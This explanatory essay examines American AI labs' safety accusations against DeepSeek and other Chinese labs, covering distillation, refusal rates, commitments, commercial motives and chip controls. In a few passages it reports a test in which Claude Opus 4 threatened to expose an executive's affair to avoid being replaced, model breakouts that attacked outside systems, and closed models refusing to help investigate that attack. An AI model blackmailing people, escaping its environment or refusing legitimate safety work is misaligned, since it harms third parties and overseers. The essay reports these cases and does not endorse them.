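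Lehane also asked for relief from state AI laws, citing 781 bills introduced in state legislatures that year. Under his proposal, companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government would receive liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such rules, he cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that this gives China an advantage.

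He asked the government to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work under fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. He expected Chinese developers to use the material regardless. If American companies could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

These requests depend little on whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous prompts. The proposed ban on models is based on privacy and security, and the copyright request on access to data. The request about state laws is in some tension with the complaint about safeguards, because OpenAI was seeking exemption from laws that might have required stronger safeguards in the US. Lehane did propose federal testing and technical standards, but participation would have been voluntary.

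That August, OpenAI had just released open-weights models when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that otherwise "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models" (Fortune, 2025). He said this was one factor in the decision to release them. His remark was about which models developers would build on, not how safe those models were.

### The distillation accusations of February 2026

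OpenAI raised DeepSeek again on 12 February 2026, in a letter (called a memo in the press) to the House Select Committee on China. Mahmood, a policy analyst who testified to the committee that April, cites the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs by distilling their models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Its evidence was an internal review and activity it had seen on its own platform, neither of which outsiders can check. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, accepted the accusation the same day and described the Chinese Communist Party's playbook as "steal, copy, and kill".

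OpenAI argued in the memo that safeguards often get lost when a lab copies capabilities through distillation, which makes misuse easier in fields such as biology and chemistry. Seetharaman and Arámburo, writing for Reuters, also quote the phrase "actively cutting corners", which is a charge about conduct as well as about models. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary by the think tank FDD, describes a more serious allegation of potential efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. FDD gives no details, and Bloomberg's account does not include this allegation.

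Anthropic made a similar accusation on 23 February against the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. It said the labs mainly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and then, more cautiously, that they were "unlikely to retain" them, but it reported no test of either claim.

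The White House soon made a stronger version of this argument. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an April 2026 memo in which the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". OpenAI had said that safeguards often get lost, which can happen without intent.

### Whether distillation makes a model less safe

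This could plausibly happen if a lab trains its model on millions of another model's answers about coding. The lab's model would get better at coding, but the answers would include few examples of refusing a dangerous request. The lab also wouldn't get the filters that run outside the original model. According to Just Security, academic and industry research suggests that adversarial distillation can erode safety training.

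That does not make the finished model unsafe, because the lab can add its own safety training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Georgetown University research centre, points out in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation is one part of a longer training process and cannot copy a model wholesale. American labs also distil their own models, as Google does when it makes its faster Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. If distillation ruled out good safeguards, those models could not have them either. A lab that did not distil American models would also produce a model without safeguards if it skipped safety training.

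Cisco's test does not support the companies' argument. Singer and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the distillation they describe is DeepSeek's use of its own large model to train smaller ones, not the copying of ChatGPT. They also had no version of R1 trained differently to compare it with.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on another lab's outputs and one on material from elsewhere, and compare how often each refused before and after identical safety training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported such an experiment. Anthropic also did not check whether MiniMax, with almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, had weaker safeguards.

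The released models give only indirect evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses blunt requests, so a lab accused of distillation can evidently still train a model to refuse. In Reflection AI's comparison, Nvidia's American model also had a low refusal rate on biology. Both results suggest a lab's own safety training matters a lot.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Distillation can give a careless lab dangerous capabilities sooner and more cheaply, without any of the original developer's safety work. How much sooner is unclear. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese developers at least somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

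### DeepSeek's safety commitments

The charge of cutting corners is harder to test than a refusal rate because outsiders see little of how a lab works, but they can check what it publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework, and critics of DeepSeek object that it has none.

In December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. CAICT, an institute under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments, and Scott Singer thinks this official backing gives them extra weight.

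He also found the text very close to the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had made in Seoul in May 2024, with some identical wording. The Chinese version has more on data security and a specific line on open-source models. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, the levels of risk a company will not cross, and on what it will do if a model reaches them. A company sets these out in a safety framework. The Chinese commitments do not have that focus, so a company could sign them without publishing one.

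The Chinese institutions moved closer to the Seoul approach in July 2025. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added the prevention of frontier AI risks, and CAICT promised to follow up through disclosures and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers newsletter disputes this, saying the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. The reader also says that DeepSeek and others disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the original commitments. If so, DeepSeek has given some account of its safety work, though that account might not include any red lines.

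CAICT also tested 15 models from three Chinese companies that month, including two DeepSeek models. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has anonymised most of the safety test results it reports, which limits what the public can learn about any one lab.

DeepSeek has therefore made some safety commitments, in December 2024, and published some safety work, including tests of R1 in its 2025 *Nature* paper. The narrower criticism still looks right, since neither the commitments nor the paper is a safety framework. DeepSeek is not unusual in this. AI Frontiers calls compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy worldwide and reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. But Chinese developers had a domestic example to follow, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab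 published a detailed framework that year with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China.

DeepSeek's failure to fix a publicly known weakness before releasing V4 Pro is more telling than the missing document. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for V4 Pro's less capable predecessor worked on V4 Pro without any changes.

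## The objection that these claims serve export controls and an AI race

Critics say American AI companies' warnings about Chinese labs protect the companies' own sales, push the United States and China into a race, and hold Chinese labs to a standard that American labs also fail. DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but that neither makes American companies fair judges of Chinese labs nor settles what governments should do.

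### Commercial interest

In March 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called OpenAI's letter to the White House "neo-mercantilist", a term for using trade policy to build up state power. The group argued that OpenAI wanted to become a national champion under government protection, and that the company used "alignment with democratic values" to mean "using our product". It also considered OpenAI hypocritical for praising free markets while asking for limits on Chinese competitors.

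The group overstated OpenAI's request when it wrote that the company wanted to ban Chinese models throughout the top tier of countries. In the letter, OpenAI asked for a ban only on models that violate privacy and create security risks. The group also stated flatly that DeepSeek receives no state subsidy, but gave no more evidence than OpenAI had given for the opposite.

The companies' earlier policy goals are better evidence of self-interest. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became well known. OpenAI wanted to train on copyrighted work, and Meta wanted no export controls on open models like its own. The columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, added that Anthropic also used "the specter of DeepSeek" to make its case.

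David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now an outside adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that he wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to remove their open-source competition.

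Chinese state media make a similar case. In September 2026 People's Daily carried a Global Times article in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company's valuation rises when the public sees it as "strategic infrastructure". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in May and reported that the company was preparing a stock-market listing.

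Those who raise this objection have interests too. Beijing wants American chips. Chinese outlets reported Washington's restrictions on Anthropic "with glee", according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to withhold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sacks has invested in Meta and xAI, two of Anthropic's competitors.

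### The July 2026 dispute over open-weights models

These accusations escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Axios reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several such measures the year before, including trade restrictions on Chinese labs and an order making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked them all.

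On 24 July, 25 companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, which urged Washington not to restrict open models. The number of signatories later rose to 77, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that a separate group representing nearly 200 start-ups warned that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

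OpenAI and Google first abstained, then signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's position had shifted since March 2025, when it suggested banning certain Chinese models. It now had its own open models to defend. It could also sign without dropping its complaints about distillation, because the letter called for targeted legal and commercial measures against the practice.

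Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or terrorists from using them, or stop China from secretly training a model for its army. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

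He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years.

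None of Anthropic's public proposals contradicts Amodei's narrow denial, though one comes close. In June 2025 Clark asked Congress for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Anyone abroad can download published weights, so such a rule could stop American companies from releasing the affected models openly, though Clark did not mention open models. Axios quotes an anonymous source saying that leading labs "or their allies" brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs.

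The denial also leaves most of the commercial objection unanswered. Chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and limits on distillation protect its models from imitation. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a rich company can more easily afford it than a small one. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) therefore treats all three proposals as protection for a closed-model business.

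### Motives and published measurements

Anthropic's possible commercial motive is a good reason to check its measurements, but it doesn't make them wrong. R1-0528 refused 4 of Anthropic's 24 questions, and testers with different interests, including DeepSeek itself, have also found weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards.

Motive matters more when a company chooses which results to publish. Suppose a company's model and a rival's are equally safe, and the company compares them in 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of making the rival's model look significantly worse by accident. The chance of at least one such result is 64%. If the company publishes only such results, it will mislead readers even if every number is correct.

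Several teams got similar results for DeepSeek, so chance does not explain them, but selective reporting by the companies limits what the public can compare them with. Amodei ranked DeepSeek's model against others, which implies that Anthropic had results for those models, but Clark's testimony gave figures only for DeepSeek and Claude. Without the other figures, the public cannot tell whether DeepSeek was far below other companies' models or only slightly below. OpenAI's letter also left out GPT-4o's poor result in Cisco's test.

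Clark did publish some results that weakened his warning, such as R1's low scores on dangerous biology. Those scores also supported another point in his testimony, that the United States was ahead.

### Warnings that feed a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the idea of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost only Westerners promote the stronger versions of this idea, many of whom stand to gain through investments or looser regulation. He writes that there is a race to human-level AI, but that it is mostly between American companies.

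Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how such talk could do harm. If the United States and China each put enormous value on finishing first, they have less time to make AI safe, and they move money and people out of safety research. Racing also makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety research, and it encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. China may not be racing now, but it may feel compelled to start if Americans insist that it is.

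There are signs of this in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu also reacted, in a blog post published on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay on slowing down. The post went viral, and Zhang (2026) translates parts of it for ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu optimises the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and he expects AI to match him at it within six months or a year. He says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems without him. He chose DeepSeek because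 it gives its models away. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and he compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China. Most online comments she found supported Liu. One post and its readers cannot represent all Chinese engineers, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Still, Liu argues much as Amodei did in 2025 that his rivals will not stop and must not be the ones in control. Zhang also thinks that Chinese observers underestimate how sincere Amodei is when they look for a commercial or anti-Chinese plan behind his views.

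Amodei answers the race objection by arguing that a lead gives more time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's argument assumes the American government would use a lead for safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which adding competitors sometimes increases the danger and sometimes reduces it. The model varies the number of competitors, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of a larger lead.

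The claim that China is not racing has become harder to defend, at least when it is made about Chinese companies. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder is devoted to building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Moonshot states the same goal. There is weaker evidence that the Chinese government is racing. Transformer reports that the government's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and does not mention general intelligence, and the state has not gathered the country's computing power into one project.

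Clark talked about a race when he reported a refusal rate to Congress, though he could have reported the rate without doing so. His first point was that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and his second was that winning would not be enough without safety.

### Accident risk "at home" and in China

Clark's testimony is also the most open to the charge of a double standard. He told the committee about an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive backed down. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. He said of this risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

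The events of 2026 make the first half of that sentence hard to accept. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. China Daily used the OpenAI incident against Amodei. It reported that several leading closed models refused to help investigate the attack because of their guardrails, and that the investigators finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. If so, refusals can sometimes hinder safety work.

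Clark may have meant only that Americans can regulate American labs but have no authority over Chinese ones. This reading has some support. After a dispute over a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The government could not have forced DeepSeek to do the same, and nobody could have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded. But a lack of American authority does not mean that nobody in China can manage the risk.

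In some ways, the Chinese government regulates its AI companies more tightly than the US government does. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules heavily emphasize political content, which fits Clark's observation that DeepSeek's models show the most intervention on topics involving party doctrine. They are much weaker evidence that anyone tests for loss of control.

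Chinese institutions also do safety research. State-backed researchers have tested DeepSeek's models and criticised them, and Shanghai AI Lab has published a framework for frontier risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how leading Chinese AI researchers set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. This work doesn't show that DeepSeek manages accident risk well, but it does make "can't manage it in China" too sweeping a claim. Clark also cited no test of accident risk in a Chinese model.

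Comparing whole countries also hides large differences between companies. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones, but says that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves. No Chinese lab has reported an escape like OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects better control, less capable models or less disclosure.

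### From low refusal rates to chip controls

Amodei's original case for chip controls did not depend on refusals, but Clark linked the two in his testimony. After describing the missing safeguards and the accident risk, he wrote "In light of this" and put stronger chip controls first among his recommendations. Amodei made a weaker link in July 2026, writing that chip controls help "indirectly" against misuse by slowing the development of models that American law can't reach. The argument from low refusal rates to chip controls requires several further premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

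Low refusal rates support the lab leaders' claims only if they reflect a lack of effort on safety. There is fair evidence of this for DeepSeek, which released V4 Pro vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. But a low refusal rate alone is weak evidence of a lack of effort, because a lab may rely on filters that a test of downloaded weights would miss.

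The weakness would also have to last for years, because chip controls take that long to have their full effect. So far it has lasted for sensitive biology questions, but less so for blunt requests, and nobody can confidently predict whether this will continue. Reflection AI's Beam shows that an open model can refuse far more often, so a Chinese lab could probably improve quickly if it chose to, with or without American chips.

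There is stronger evidence that fewer chips slow Chinese labs down. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." But Phenomenal World (2025) considers the controls at least as likely to have stimulated innovation in China as to have held it back. Amodei himself writes that distillation can bring Chinese models "within a few months" of American ones despite the chip shortage.

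A delay of that length does little to prevent misuse. Kimi K3 already beats human experts on practical questions about dangerous pathogens, and people anywhere can download it. Chip controls on China would not stop those people from running it, or affect an American open model with the same capabilities. Amodei thinks the best way to address misuse is to test models directly before release.

The hardest part to judge is whether the delay justifies the possible loss of cooperation. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, though he allows that the trade-off might be worthwhile. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. During the July dispute, Beijing threatened reprisals if Washington penalised Chinese AI companies.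 But that autumn's hotline agreement shows that controls do not rule out all cooperation.

Nobody has measured how much safety either a delay or an agreement would provide. Amodei's plan needs both, because Beijing would have to join safety testing while Washington continued to withhold US chips. He wrote in July that the testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and he thought China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.
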